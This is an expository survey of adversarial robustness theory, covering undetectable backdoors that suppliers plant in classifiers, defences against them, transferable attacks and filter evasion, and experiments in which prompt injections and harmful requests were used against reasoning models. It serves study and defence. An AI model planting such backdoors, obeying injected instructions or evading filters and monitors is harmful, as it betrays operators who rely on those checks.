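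This version assumes only that one-way functions exist. Degwekar and colleagues also describe a task for which a robust classifier exists but is infeasible even to run. They construct it by replacing $F_k$ with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute better than by guessing.

In all of these tasks, somebody has deliberately hidden a secret in the data. Degwekar and colleagues prove a converse to find out whether the same thing could happen with natural data. Suppose that an efficient robust classifier exists for some task but no efficient learner can find one. The classifier can tell examples of the two classes apart even after an attacker has altered them, so the altered examples do differ, but no efficient learner can distinguish them. An older theorem in cryptography makes it possible to build a one-way function from any two sources with these properties.

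Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result because either people can efficiently learn a robust classifier or the task provides a new basis for cryptography. They would be very surprised if classifying photographs of everyday objects provided such a basis. Their optimistic reading is that a good learning algorithm exists for natural tasks, but nobody has found it yet.

Their definition of "hard to learn" requires a single efficient attacker who reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guesswork. Image classification doesn't seem to fit this definition, because adversarially trained networks still label nearly half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas guessing among ten classes would get 10% right. Raising accuracy on attacked images to 95% could be infeasible even if no one could construct a one-way function from that difficulty. The win-win result makes one extreme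 form of hardness unlikely for natural images but has little bearing on milder forms.

A task can be computationally hard for both the learner and the attacker. Garg and colleagues take a task in which no efficient learner can find a robust classifier and add signatures to its examples. An attacker with unlimited computing power can then fool any classifier that an efficient learner produces by making relatively few changes, but a classifier that checks the signatures withstands every efficient attacker, even one who makes many more changes.

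### When hardness protects the attacker

Attackers can also use computationally hard problems, for example in transferable attacks, which fool every defender below a given size. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some contrived language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that there are puzzles nobody can solve in less than a set amount of computing time.

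A classifier's supplier can also build in a way to evade it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from an outside company. The detector is 90% accurate, but the company has hidden a backdoor in it, a modification that makes it misclassify inputs containing a secret trigger. For a fee, the company tells tax evaders how to spell their addresses so that the detector passes their returns.

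Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting undetectable backdoors in machine learning models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a model's supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, extended the approach to modern image networks, but they only conjecture that nobody can detect the resulting backdoors.

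The tax authority can still defend itself without finding out whether the detector has a backdoor. It can try to notice when somebody uses the trigger, or it can use the detector in a way that makes a backdoor harmless.

### Noticing the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the chances of noticing a trigger in a game with four steps.

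1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class of functions.
2. A referee draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

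The trigger must be random and chosen after $f$. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on a different input. The defender would then see a function that outputs 0 on the input in front of her, as she nearly always would in the honest case, and could only guess.

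If the defender has unlimited computing time, her chances depend on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The class of filters that block every score above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold blocks the lower of two scores and passes the higher. The class of linear filters with 1,000 word weights and a threshold has a VC dimension of 1,001. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best probability of winning is below 1 by an amount proportional to the VC dimension times $\varepsilon$, until she can do no better than guess.

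The defender predicts what the function should output on the input from its outputs elsewhere, and flags the input if the actual output differs. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor affects one input in 100,000. From 10,000 random examples, a known prediction method errs at most 0.1% of the time on a function with no backdoor. About 10% of such batches include an input that the backdoor affects, which may spoil the prediction. Since most batches contain no such input, the defender repeats the procedure with fresh batches and takes a majority vote.

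This guarantee is much less useful for large neural networks. If the VC dimension is a million, it covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a million. The defender may also need an infeasible amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues show that she can efficiently defend any class of functions that she could efficiently learn from examples, as well as some that she could not. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once.

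If certain cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defence against backdoors exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size. The attacker takes a pseudorandom function and obfuscates its code so that nobody can extract the key. He plants the backdoor by flipping the function's output on the trigger. The correct output looks random to the defender, who therefore cannot tell that it has been flipped.

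### Correcting the answer without looking for the backdoor

Some defences remove backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir. The underlying technique dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists worked out how to get correct answers from faulty programs.

Suppose a program is meant to multiply its input by a fixed number, here 7, and return the last two digits. The program is wrong on 15% of inputs, and an attacker may have chosen which ones. A user wants the answer for 37 but doesn't trust the program on that input. She picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 90, and adds it to 37, which gives 27 once she drops the hundreds. The program returns 89 for 27 and 30 for 90. She subtracts and gets 59, which is correct because 7 × 37 = 259.

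She never asked about 37. Each of her two questions, taken alone, was a completely random number, so each had a 15% chance of getting a wrong answer, and the result is wrong at most 30% of the time. If she repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, she is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. She needs to know that the correct function is a multiplication, but not that the multiplier is 7 or where the errors are.

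Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For a suspicious input, their procedure queries the model on several related random inputs. Each looks like an ordinary example, and the answers together determine the output for the original input. They can produce an entire clean model for another family, which includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few features. None of these procedures needs access to the model's parameters.

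Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that the result is accurate on average, though not necessarily on every input, and that it is essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor. The tax authority would still make some mistakes, but the company could no longer sell a way to trigger them.

Randomised smoothing also combines answers to several queries, but all the queries lie close to the original input. A supplier can corrupt the answers throughout that neighbourhood while hardly affecting the model's overall accuracy. Self-correction avoids this by spreading its queries over the full range of ordinary inputs.

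In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs and the trigger is random. Goldwasser and colleagues instead assume that the distribution is untampered and the attacker chooses the input. This is closer to evasion, since tax evaders write their own returns. But their method requires the function that relates a return's contents to fraud to have a simple mathematical form, and nobody has shown that it does. If it did, the tax authority might be able to learn the function from its own records. As Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge, cleaning up a suspect model is worthwhile only when it takes fewer resources than training a new one.

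## When does a defence exist against an attacker with limited computing power?

Self-correction works only if the correct answers have a simple mathematical form. There is a partial answer to the more general question of whether a task has any defence when attacker and defender both have limited computing power. For classification, either a defence exists or a single attack fools every defender, provided the successful side has roughly the square of the other side's resources. For tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, neither may exist if that side's advantage is slightly smaller.

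### A contest between circuits

Attacks that fool one model often fool others too. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) study when this has to happen. They ask whether a single attack beats every model if each model has some attack that beats it. They treat the attacker and the defender as circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute one bit from one or two others. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which is close to the number of steps an ordinary program would need for the same calculation.

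The contest has three steps.

1. A referee draws a task at random. It consists of a distribution of natural inputs and a function $h$ that gives the correct label for every input. The players don't see the draw, but both can ask for labelled examples.
2. The attacker sends an input $x$.
3. The defender outputs a label $y$ and decides whether to flag $x$ as suspicious.

Without the random draw, a circuit could have the answers built in, leaving nothing to learn. No perturbation set limits what the attacker can send. But $h$ still determines the correct label, so a spammer wins only if the message that gets through is spam.

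A transferable attack is one attack procedure that beats every defender up to a given size. Whatever rule such a defender uses, two conditions must hold:

$$\Pr[y\neq h(x)]\ \ge\ c,\qquad \big|\Pr[\text{flag}\mid x\text{ from the attacker}]-\Pr[\text{flag}\mid x\text{ natural}]\big|<d.$$

An attack succeeds if the defender mislabels at least a share $c$ of the attacker's inputs and flags them about as often as natural ones. Each condition is easy to meet on its own. The attacker could send bizarre inputs that no small circuit can label, but the defender would flag them. He could forward natural inputs, but she would label those correctly.

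In an adversarial defence, the defender moves first. She trains a model with low error on natural inputs and publishes it with her flagging rule, keeping private only a string of random bits and training data. For every attacker up to a given size, either the model must label most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or the rule must flag them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

A task might seem to have neither. A transferable attack has to beat all small defenders, and an adversarial defence has to withstand all small attackers. Suppose there are only two attacks and two defences, with these scores for the defender:

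| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Attack 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the defender needs a score of 0.5, each defence withstands a different one of the two attacks and fails against the other. But if she chooses her defence by tossing a fair coin, she scores 0.55 on average against either attack. If she needed 0.6, the attacker could choose between the attacks by tossing a fair coin and hold either defence to 0.55 on average.

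By von Neumann's theorem, when the attacker and defender are circuits of limited size, one of them can always beat every opponent within that limit by choosing at random among several circuits. However, a circuit that makes this random choice has to contain all of the circuits it chooses from, so the winner must be larger than the opponents it beats.

### From three possibilities to two

Głuch (also spelled Gluch), Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, used this idea to prove that every learnable classification task has an adversarial defence, a transferable attack or a watermark. A watermark here is a set of hidden mistakes that lets someone who trained a model prove that it is hers. She publishes the model and keeps a list of natural-looking inputs that it often gets wrong. Someone who copies the model and has much less computing power can neither recognise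 these inputs nor correct the answers, but someone who trained his own model with resources like hers could label most of them correctly.

Gluch and colleagues later noticed that one can turn such a watermark into a transferable attack, because its inputs fool every small defender, including those who have the model. They therefore needed only two possibilities. If a circuit somewhat smaller than $\sqrt S$ can learn the task, and running the learned model takes at most about $S$ gates, at least one of these exists:

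- a transferable attack of size about $S$ that beats every defender much smaller than $\sqrt S$;
- an adversarial defence of size about $S$ that withstands every attacker much smaller than $\sqrt S$.

Both can exist for the same task, because they concern different contests. (Which one exists can also vary with the length of the inputs, so strictly the theorem guarantees one of them for at least half of all lengths.)

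The 2024 proof also yields two possibilities, an attack or a defence, if watermarks count as attacks, but its guarantees are weak. Suppose an attack must make every small defender err at least 10% of the time. The 2024 proof allows the flag rates on attacks and natural inputs to differ by up to 80 percentage points, so the attacks could be easy to detect. The new proof reduces the maximum difference to 1 point. If the task has a defence instead, the new proof lowers the limit on the errors an undetected attacker can cause from 44% to 25%.

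### Why the gap is quadratic

The proof combines the two conditions for a transferable attack into a single payoff for the defender. Leaving out small corrections, it is

$$M=\frac{\Pr[\text{label correct}]}{1-c}+\frac{\text{difference in flag rates}}{d}.$$

Suppose the attacker has a mixture of circuits that keeps $M$ below 1 against every small defender. Neither term of $M$ is negative, so each is below 1. The defender is then wrong with probability above $c$, and the flag rates differ by less than $d$, so the mixture is a transferable attack. If the attacker has no such mixture, then the defender has a mixture that keeps $M$ at 1 or more against every small attacker, by von Neumann's theorem.

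These mixtures could include an astronomical number of circuits. Richard Lipton and Neal Young showed in 1994 that a fairly small sample is enough. Draw $k$ circuits at random from the best mixture and use each equally often. Against any one opponent, the sample's average payoff falls short by more than a share $\gamma$ of the range of payoffs with probability at most $e^{-2k\gamma^2}$, for the same reason that a large opinion poll is rarely far off. If there are $N$ possible opponents, some sample does well against all of them at once when

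$$k\approx\frac{\ln N}{2\gamma^2}.$$

Take circuits of 1,000 gates. Each gate needs about 24 bits to describe, ten to name each of the two gates it reads and four for what it does with them. There are then about $2^{24{,}000}$ circuits, and with $\gamma=0.1$ the sample has to contain about 830,000 of them. In general, opponents of size $s$ require a sample of about $s\log s$ circuits. Each has about $s$ gates, so the whole mixture has roughly

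$$s\log s\times s=s^2\log s$$

gates. With a budget of $S$, a player can therefore mix circuits of size about $\sqrt S$, and the proof guarantees victory only over opponents of that size.

If the attacker wins the game, the sampled mixture is his transferable attack. If the defender wins, she must still add a public model, because an adversarial defence has to publish one for the attacker to study, and the attackers in the game never saw one. She trains an ordinary model $f$ and publishes it, but keeps her mixture's random choices secret. She also tosses a private coin. If it lands heads, her rule flags the inputs that the mixture would flag; if tails, it flags those on which the mixture and $f$ give different labels.

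Seeing $f$ doesn't help the attacker much, because a small circuit can learn the task and he could have trained such a model himself. He and his training procedure together still form a small circuit, so the mixture either flags his inputs at a different rate or labels many of them correctly. A different flag rate exposes him when the coin lands on heads. Correct labels expose him on tails, because they differ from $f$'s labels wherever $f$ is wrong. He goes undetected only if $f$ is right often enough to meet the limit on errors.

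This argument works only if every input has exactly one correct label. Two different poems could both be good answers to the same request, so a disagreement wouldn't prove that either is wrong.

### How much the theorem promises

I think Gluch and colleagues are too optimistic when they call the result good news either way, on the grounds that either a defence exists or there is no point in trying harder with the resources in question. Suppose a small circuit can learn a task with an error of 1%. The defence in their theorem lets an attacker cause errors on up to 25% of his inputs without showing up in the flag rate. If he causes more, the theorem only requires the flag rate to change by 0.005 percentage points. An operator would need tens or hundreds of millions of inputs to distinguish such a change from chance. A particular task may have a much better defence, but the theorem doesn't guarantee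 one that could raise the alarm over a single message.

The computing budgets are also very unequal. As a rule of thumb, Głuch and colleagues suggest that a defender needs about $T^2$ operations to withstand an attacker limited to $T$ operations. A modern graphics processor performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, so withstanding an attack that runs on it for one second would require $10^{30}$ operations, or about 32 million years on the same processor. If both players have similar budgets, the theorem doesn't determine who wins.

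Głuch and colleagues add that if a defender uses $T^2$ computation and still fails, this is evidence that the task has a transferable attack. I would treat it as weak evidence. The proof shows that good mixtures exist but gives no practical way to find them, so the defender may have used the wrong method.

### A simple task with a defence

Some tasks have much better defences than the theorem guarantees. Suppose a drug is toxic above some unknown dose, and a classifier must label doses as safe or toxic. The training examples include a safe dose of 40 mg and a toxic one of 43 mg, with none in between. Every dose up to 40 mg must then be safe and every dose from 43 mg up must be toxic, so the defender flags only the doses between them. The attacker can ask about any dose and use unlimited computation, but the model can only be wrong on doses the defender flags. If natural questions are spread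 evenly from 0 to 100 mg, the defender flags about 3% of them.

The general rule is to flag an input if two functions that might be correct both fit the training examples but give the input different labels. Głuch and colleagues prove that defences against attackers with unlimited computing power exist for tasks with a bounded VC dimension. A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, so a defender who allowed every function it can compute would flag nearly every new input.

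### A transferable attack from public-key encryption

The known examples of tasks with a transferable attack come from cryptography. In public-key encryption, the receiver creates two keys. She publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps the other private to decrypt them. Encryption must use fresh randomness, because otherwise someone who intercepted an encrypted "yes" or "no" could encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matched. The scheme is secure if no attacker with limited computing power can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 noticeably better than by guessing.

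Gluch and colleagues turn any such scheme into a classification task. A natural input contains a public key $\mathsf{pk}$, a random bit $y$ and an encryption of the same bit:

$$x=\big(\mathsf{pk},\ y,\ \mathrm{Enc}_{\mathsf{pk}}(y)\big).$$

Each natural input contains a bit in plain text next to an encryption of the same bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. The defender never makes a mistake on these inputs because she can read the label in plain text. The attacker instead encrypts a random bit and writes another random bit beside it. The visible bit is then independent of the label, so the defender is wrong about half the time. She also can't detect the attack, because checking whether the two bits match would reveal the encrypted one.

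This attacker doesn't need more computing power than the defender. The same short procedure beats every defender who can't break the encryption.

One can modify any classification task in the same way, by attaching an encrypted 0 to every natural input and having an encrypted 1 reverse the correct label. In spam filtering, whether a message is spam would then depend on a bit that its recipient can't read. That makes the example artificial, because people can usually recognise real spam from its contents without decrypting anything.

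The 2024 attack by Głuch and colleagues uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Natural inputs are points on a circle, a line through the centre separates the two labels, and half of the inputs arrive encrypted. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks a point close to it and encrypts that point. The defender can compute an encrypted answer but can't tell that the point is unusually hard to classify.

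Suppose the attacker uses on the order of 100 examples to learn the line with a 1% error rate on natural inputs. The defender may use on the order of 10,000 examples, which reduces her error rate to about 0.1%. Nearly all of her remaining mistakes are close to the line, so she still mislabels about 10% of the attacker's encrypted points. Half of his inputs have to be unencrypted to match the natural mix, so her overall error rate on his inputs is about 5%.

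Głuch and colleagues also prove that any task with a transferable attack yields two sources of data that differ greatly but that small circuits can't tell apart. Such pairs are a standard ingredient of cryptography. As with the win-win result of Degwekar and colleagues, it would be surprising to get one from everyday photographs. But the proof covers only attackers no larger than the defenders they beat, so it isn't evidence against a much larger attacker having a transferable attack on a natural task.

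### Two other theories of detection

In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser and several colleagues studied a defender who sees a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering and may abstain on some of them. According to Gluch and colleagues, she makes few errors on the inputs she labels and rarely abstains on natural ones. An adversarial defence gives a weaker guarantee, since it has to meet only one of its two conditions for each attacker and may flag any share of natural inputs. The 2020 result also holds against attackers with unlimited computing power, but only for tasks with a bounded VC dimension.

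The batch matters because a hundred odd messages out of a hundred probably aren't all innocent, even though any one of them may well be. Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that this kind of defence needs large batches if attackers can send arbitrary inputs. A car reading a traffic sign can't wait for a batch, though a mail service perhaps can.

Florian Tramèr showed in 2022 that when attackers may make only small changes, detecting altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly, if one ignores computing time. To see why, suppose a system labels every original input correctly without flagging it, and either flags or correctly labels anything within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. An attacker moves an input by up to $\epsilon/2$. The defender searches the points within $\epsilon/2$ of what she received until she finds one that the system doesn't flag. The search succeeds because the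 original is among them. The point she finds lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, so its label is correct.

The defender now has a robust classifier for changes half as large, although the search could take longer than the age of the universe. A detector that seems far more robust than any known classifier therefore deserves some suspicion, but detection could still be easier than robust classification for a defender with limited time. The argument doesn't apply to the contest between circuits, where the attacker's input needn't be close to any original.

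### Computing after the input arrives

In an adversarial defence, the defender fixes her model before the attacker moves. In an active adversarial defence, she also publishes a model, but she does further computation after seeing the input and answers with the result. DiffPure is active in this sense. Adaptive tests of such defences have been discouraging.

For classification, an active defence has little advantage in this theory, because the defender can move the extra computation into her flagging rule and flag any input on which its answer differs from the published model's. When inputs have many valid answers, a difference no longer shows that either answer is wrong. Gluch and colleagues construct a task of this kind on which an active defence succeeds and every published model within certain size limits fails.

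The task is built around a long calculation with no shortcut. Each state of the calculation comes with a short certificate, which anyone can check and extend by one step. A question is a certified state after $\ell$ steps, and $\ell$ is its level. A valid answer is any certified state at least $\sqrt\ell$ steps further on, so a question at level 10,000 needs an answer at level 10,100 or higher. Half of all natural questions are at level 1, a quarter at level 2, and so on. Half of the questions are also homomorphically encrypted, so the defender can compute an answer without knowing the level.

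Suppose training covers a million steps. The published model can then store certified states up to about level 1,000,000, which is enough for practically every natural question, but the attacker can still beat it.

1. He gives the model a question at level 1 and uses its answer as the next question.
2. He keeps going. Each valid answer is at least $\sqrt\ell$ levels higher, so about 2,000 rounds would take him beyond level 1,000,000, and somewhere along the way the model fails.
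3. He encrypts the question on which it failed and sends that. Half the time he sends an ordinary unencrypted question instead, to match the natural mix.

The attacker runs his trials on encrypted questions for which he holds the keys, in case the defender has hidden a better model for encrypted questions than for plain ones. The defender can't tell his encrypted question from one at level 1, and her model gives an invalid answer at least about a quarter of the time. The computation needed for the attack is roughly the square root of the computation she can use for training, multiplied by the computation needed to run the model.

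An active defender can answer the same question easily. The question contains the state at level 1,000,000, so she doesn't have to compute the earlier steps herself. She continues the calculation from that state for another 1,000 steps, under encryption if necessary. An attacker whose budget is similar to her training budget can't produce questions at much higher levels, so she never needs many more steps than that.

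The defender's method doesn't use what she learned in training. A defender only slightly larger than $\sqrt S$ can therefore withstand every attacker of size about $S$, so the task has no transferable attack between parties of these sizes. It has no adversarial defence either, since the attacker can beat every published model. The dichotomy for classification thus does not extend to tasks with many valid answers when the attacker's size advantage is just below quadratic.

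The theorem's comparison between the active defender and the published model is a little unfair, because part of the difference between them is how much computation each can use per question. The theorem requires that running the published model take much less than $\sqrt S$ computation. Without this limit, the defender could publish her whole method as the model, and it would work just as well.

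A second theorem avoids this objection by using data instead of time. Level now means the number of distinct digital signatures someone can prove they have, and signatures come only from the supply of examples. Suppose the defender trains on a million examples and keeps 250,000 signatures, while the attacker may draw 250,000 examples. He can produce a question at level 250,000 at most, which requires an answer at level 250,500. After seeing the question, the defender draws 4,000 fresh examples and uses 500 new signatures from them to reach that level. A model she published earlier couldn't reach it, however long it ran, because it can't contain signatures she hadn't yet seen.

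Both theorems need strong cryptographic assumptions. The theorem about time needs a calculation that even massively parallel computers can't shorten much, certificates that anyone can extend step by step, and a form of homomorphic encryption in which any name can serve as a public key. The computation required for each encrypted step also mustn't grow with the length of the calculation. Gluch and colleagues say they didn't try to minimise the assumptions.

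Two main questions remain open. The first is whether every learnable task with many valid answers has a transferable attack or an adversarial defence once one side has a quadratic advantage, or at least some polynomial one. The second is whether classification needs the quadratic gap. There may be a classification task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence at a smaller advantage, but the construction with certified states can't provide it, because any active defence for classification can be turned into an ordinary one.

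### Models that reason for longer

Gluch and colleagues present their theorem as formal evidence for an effect others had seen in experiments. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI language models that reason step by step before they answer. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's effort, and measured how often the attack succeeded.

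In the most controlled tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker had written. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Zaremba and colleagues tried each goal on addition, multiplication and a set of harder problems. In one type of attack, an automated attacker had up to 25 attempts at each problem. Other tests used misleading images, requests for harmful information, and web pages with planted instructions.

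In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Zaremba and colleagues hadn't trained the models against these attacks and, except with images, gave them no special defensive instructions. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training often makes it worse. By contrast, Zaremba and colleagues cite an analysis in which language models that had used more computation in their initial training were, if anything, less robust to attempts to get round their safeguards.

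More reasoning didn't always help the defender. In some tests, the first small increase in reasoning helped the attacker, perhaps because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all. Attackers could also benefit by making the model reason less. With harmful requests, they often found a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking the rules, and more reasoning didn't reliably stop them.

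Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when they had to reason for longer, provided the reasoning was hidden from the attacker. When the attacker could read it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One possible explanation is that each extra step gives the attacker another chance to succeed. If the attacker wins whenever any step contains the forbidden content, and each step independently has a 0.1% chance of containing it, the attacker wins 9.5% of the time against 100 steps and 63% against 1,000.

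*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes the hypothesis that extra computation for reasoning adds more robustness when the components of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most, and differences in model size didn't account for this. If the hypothesis is right, a defender should first train the model on attacked inputs, even if only briefly, and then have it reason for longer.

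This is compatible with the results of Zaremba and colleagues, even though they did no such training. They list several things a model needs before longer reasoning can make it safer, such as the ability to separate instructions from data and knowledge of the rules it should apply. In their view, more computation helps the model apply those rules to unfamiliar cases but doesn't supply these prerequisites.

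The theorem about active defences explains little of this. In the constructed task, the defender wins because the question contains an unfinished calculation that she can continue. Nobody has shown that recognising a planted instruction or a harmful request has that structure. The defender also ignores her trained model when she answers, whereas a language model reasons with what it learned in training. The experiments in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* suggest that this learning matters a great deal. Gluch and colleagues acknowledge the difference and leave open whether any task forces a robust defender to reuse her trained model.

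The exceptions also fall outside the theory. In the theory, the attacker never sees the defender's later computation, so the defender can't lose by revealing it. The defender also always completes her extra steps, while an attacker can sometimes get a real model to stop early. Finally, every answer in the theory is either valid or invalid, so the attacker has no ambiguous rule to exploit.

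## Can a learner keep up with evaders who respond to every update?

In the contest between circuits, each side moves once, but a mail operator gets new mail every day, and spammers respond to every change she makes to her filter. She can't expect to avoid all mistakes, but some learning algorithms have a proven limit on how many they make. This limit often depends on how many disguises each evader can choose from.

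### The repeated game

Suppose an online marketplace screens new sellers, some of whom are fraudsters. Each round has four steps.

1. The marketplace announces a rule for accepting sellers.
2. A seller sees the rule and may change his file within certain limits. He does so only if the change gets him accepted.
3. The marketplace sees the changed file, but not the original, and applies the rule.
4. It then finds out whether the seller was honest.

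The sellers can be anyone and can arrive in any order, including the worst one for the learner. A manipulation graph records the possible changes, with an arrow from file $x$ to file $x'$ if a seller whose true file is $x$ can present $x'$ instead. Let $\Delta$ be the largest number of false files that any one seller can present.

If some rule in a known list $\mathcal H$ would never have been wrong, a learner's mistake bound is the most mistakes she can make on any sequence of sellers. If every rule makes mistakes, researchers use regret, the learner's total mistakes minus those of the best fixed rule in hindsight:

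$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big[h_t(v_t(h_t))\neq y_t\big]-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big[h(v_t(h))\neq y_t\big].$$

Here $h_t$ is the rule in round $t$, $y_t$ is the true label, and $v_t(h)$ is the file that seller $t$ would present under rule $h$. This is Stackelberg regret, because sellers can respond to the comparison rule. External regret, the usual measure in online learning, holds the files fixed as presented under $h_t$.

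External regret and Stackelberg regret can differ widely. When the mail operator set her threshold at 0.2, spammers did not alter their mail and her error was 0.267. A threshold of 0.4 would have had an error of 0.133 on the same mail, so her external regret is 0.133 per message. Her Stackelberg regret is zero, because no other fixed threshold has a lower error once spammers respond to it. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) prove in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* that in some cases, for any learner who keeps one kind of regret low, the other grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

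### Learning a linear filter

Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, study a learner who doesn't know people's original features or the cost to them of changing those features. The people in their model want the highest score whatever their label, so a small change to the filter changes their behaviour only slightly. The learner can therefore try slightly different weights and move in the direction that reduces her losses. For a broad family of cost functions, her average Stackelberg regret shrinks towards zero.

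People who care only about passing behave less smoothly, since someone just within reach of the boundary moves and someone just out of reach stays put. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can make the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms, fail. The perceptron accepts an input $x$ if $w\cdot x\ge 0$, adds $x$ to the weights $w$ after wrongly rejecting it, and subtracts $x$ after wrongly accepting it. In the paper's example, Ben is qualified and has features (0, −1), while Ann, at (−1, 0), and Carl, at (−0.5, −1), are not qualified. Each can move by up to 0.5.

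1. Ann arrives while the weights are still zero. The perceptron wrongly accepts her and changes $w$ to (1, 0).
2. Ben's score is 0, so it correctly accepts him.
3. Carl moves to (0, −1), exactly where Ben is, and gets in. The perceptron subtracts these features, and $w$ becomes (1, 1).
4. Ben's score is now −1 and the boundary is 0.71 away, too far for him to reach. The perceptron wrongly rejects him and adds his features, which changes $w$ back to (1, 0).

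If Ben and Carl keep arriving in turn, the last three steps repeat forever. But the weights (1, 0.5) would classify all three people correctly, because only Ben can reach the resulting boundary.

The strategic perceptron makes two changes. First, it accepts only inputs that clear the boundary by $\alpha$, the furthest anyone can move. With weights (1, 0), Ben can then just reach the new line and Carl can't, so the algorithm makes no more mistakes after its first one. Second, if it wrongly accepts someone exactly on the line, it moves his features back by $\alpha$ before subtracting them. He may not have moved that far, but overcorrecting does no harm because it only makes an unqualified person look less qualified.

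Let $w^*$ be weights that give every qualified person an original score of at least 1 and everyone else at most −1, and let $R$ be the length of the longest original input. Each mistake increases $w\cdot w^*$ by at least 1 and $|w|^2$ by at most $(R+\alpha)^2$. After $M$ mistakes,

$$M\le w\cdot w^*\le |w|\,|w^*|\le (R+\alpha)\sqrt M\,|w^*|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le (R+\alpha)^2|w^*|^2.$$

For Ann, Ben and Carl the limit is 44 mistakes, compared with 21 for the ordinary perceptron when nobody can move. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) extends the algorithm to other ways of measuring the effort a move takes. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) shows that if people's original features are uniformly distributed, guarantees proved for the setting without disguises also hold when people can disguise themselves.

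The bound requires that a linear rule separate people's original features perfectly. Chen and colleagues drop this condition. Their learner knows that nobody can move further than some distance $\delta$, so when it sees someone at $v$, it can work out how that person would have fared under any rule whose boundary is more than $2\delta$ from $v$. However, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that this learner's regret bound depends on the data and in bad cases grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

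### The price of having many disguises

If nobody could change a file, the marketplace could use the halving algorithm, which follows the majority of the candidate rules and discards the ones that turn out wrong. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining rules, so with 1,000 rules, one of them perfect, the marketplace would make at most nine mistakes.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which halving never stops making mistakes. In marketplace terms, a seller's file can be empty or contain one of four documents: a passport, a bank letter, a tax certificate or a utility bill. Fraudsters can forge three of these, but the marketplace doesn't know which three. An honest seller starts with an empty file and can add any document. A fraudster has one forgery, which he can show or leave out. Each of the four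 candidate rules accepts a different document and nothing else.

Only one rule in four accepts any given document, so a majority vote rejects every file. An honest seller sees that no document would help, submits an empty file and is rejected. The marketplace learns that it was wrong to reject her, but it can't discard any of the rules, because she would have satisfied whichever one it had announced. It therefore rejects the next honest seller too.

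Ahmadi, Blum and Yang's remedy is a biased vote, which accepts a file if at least $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the remaining rules accept it. Here $\Delta$ is 4, so one sixth is enough. Suppose the tax certificate is the document that nobody can forge.

| Round | Rules left | Who arrives | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | Fraudster with a passport | Gets in; marketplace drops the passport rule |
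| 2 | Bank letter, tax certificate, utility bill | Honest seller | Adds a bank letter and gets in |
| 3 | Bank letter, tax certificate, utility bill | Fraudster with a bank letter | Gets in; marketplace drops the bank-letter rule |
| 4 | Tax certificate, utility bill | Fraudster with a passport | Fails |
| 5 | Tax certificate, utility bill | Fraudster with a utility bill | Gets in; marketplace drops the utility-bill rule |
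| 6 onwards | Tax certificate | Anyone | No more mistakes |

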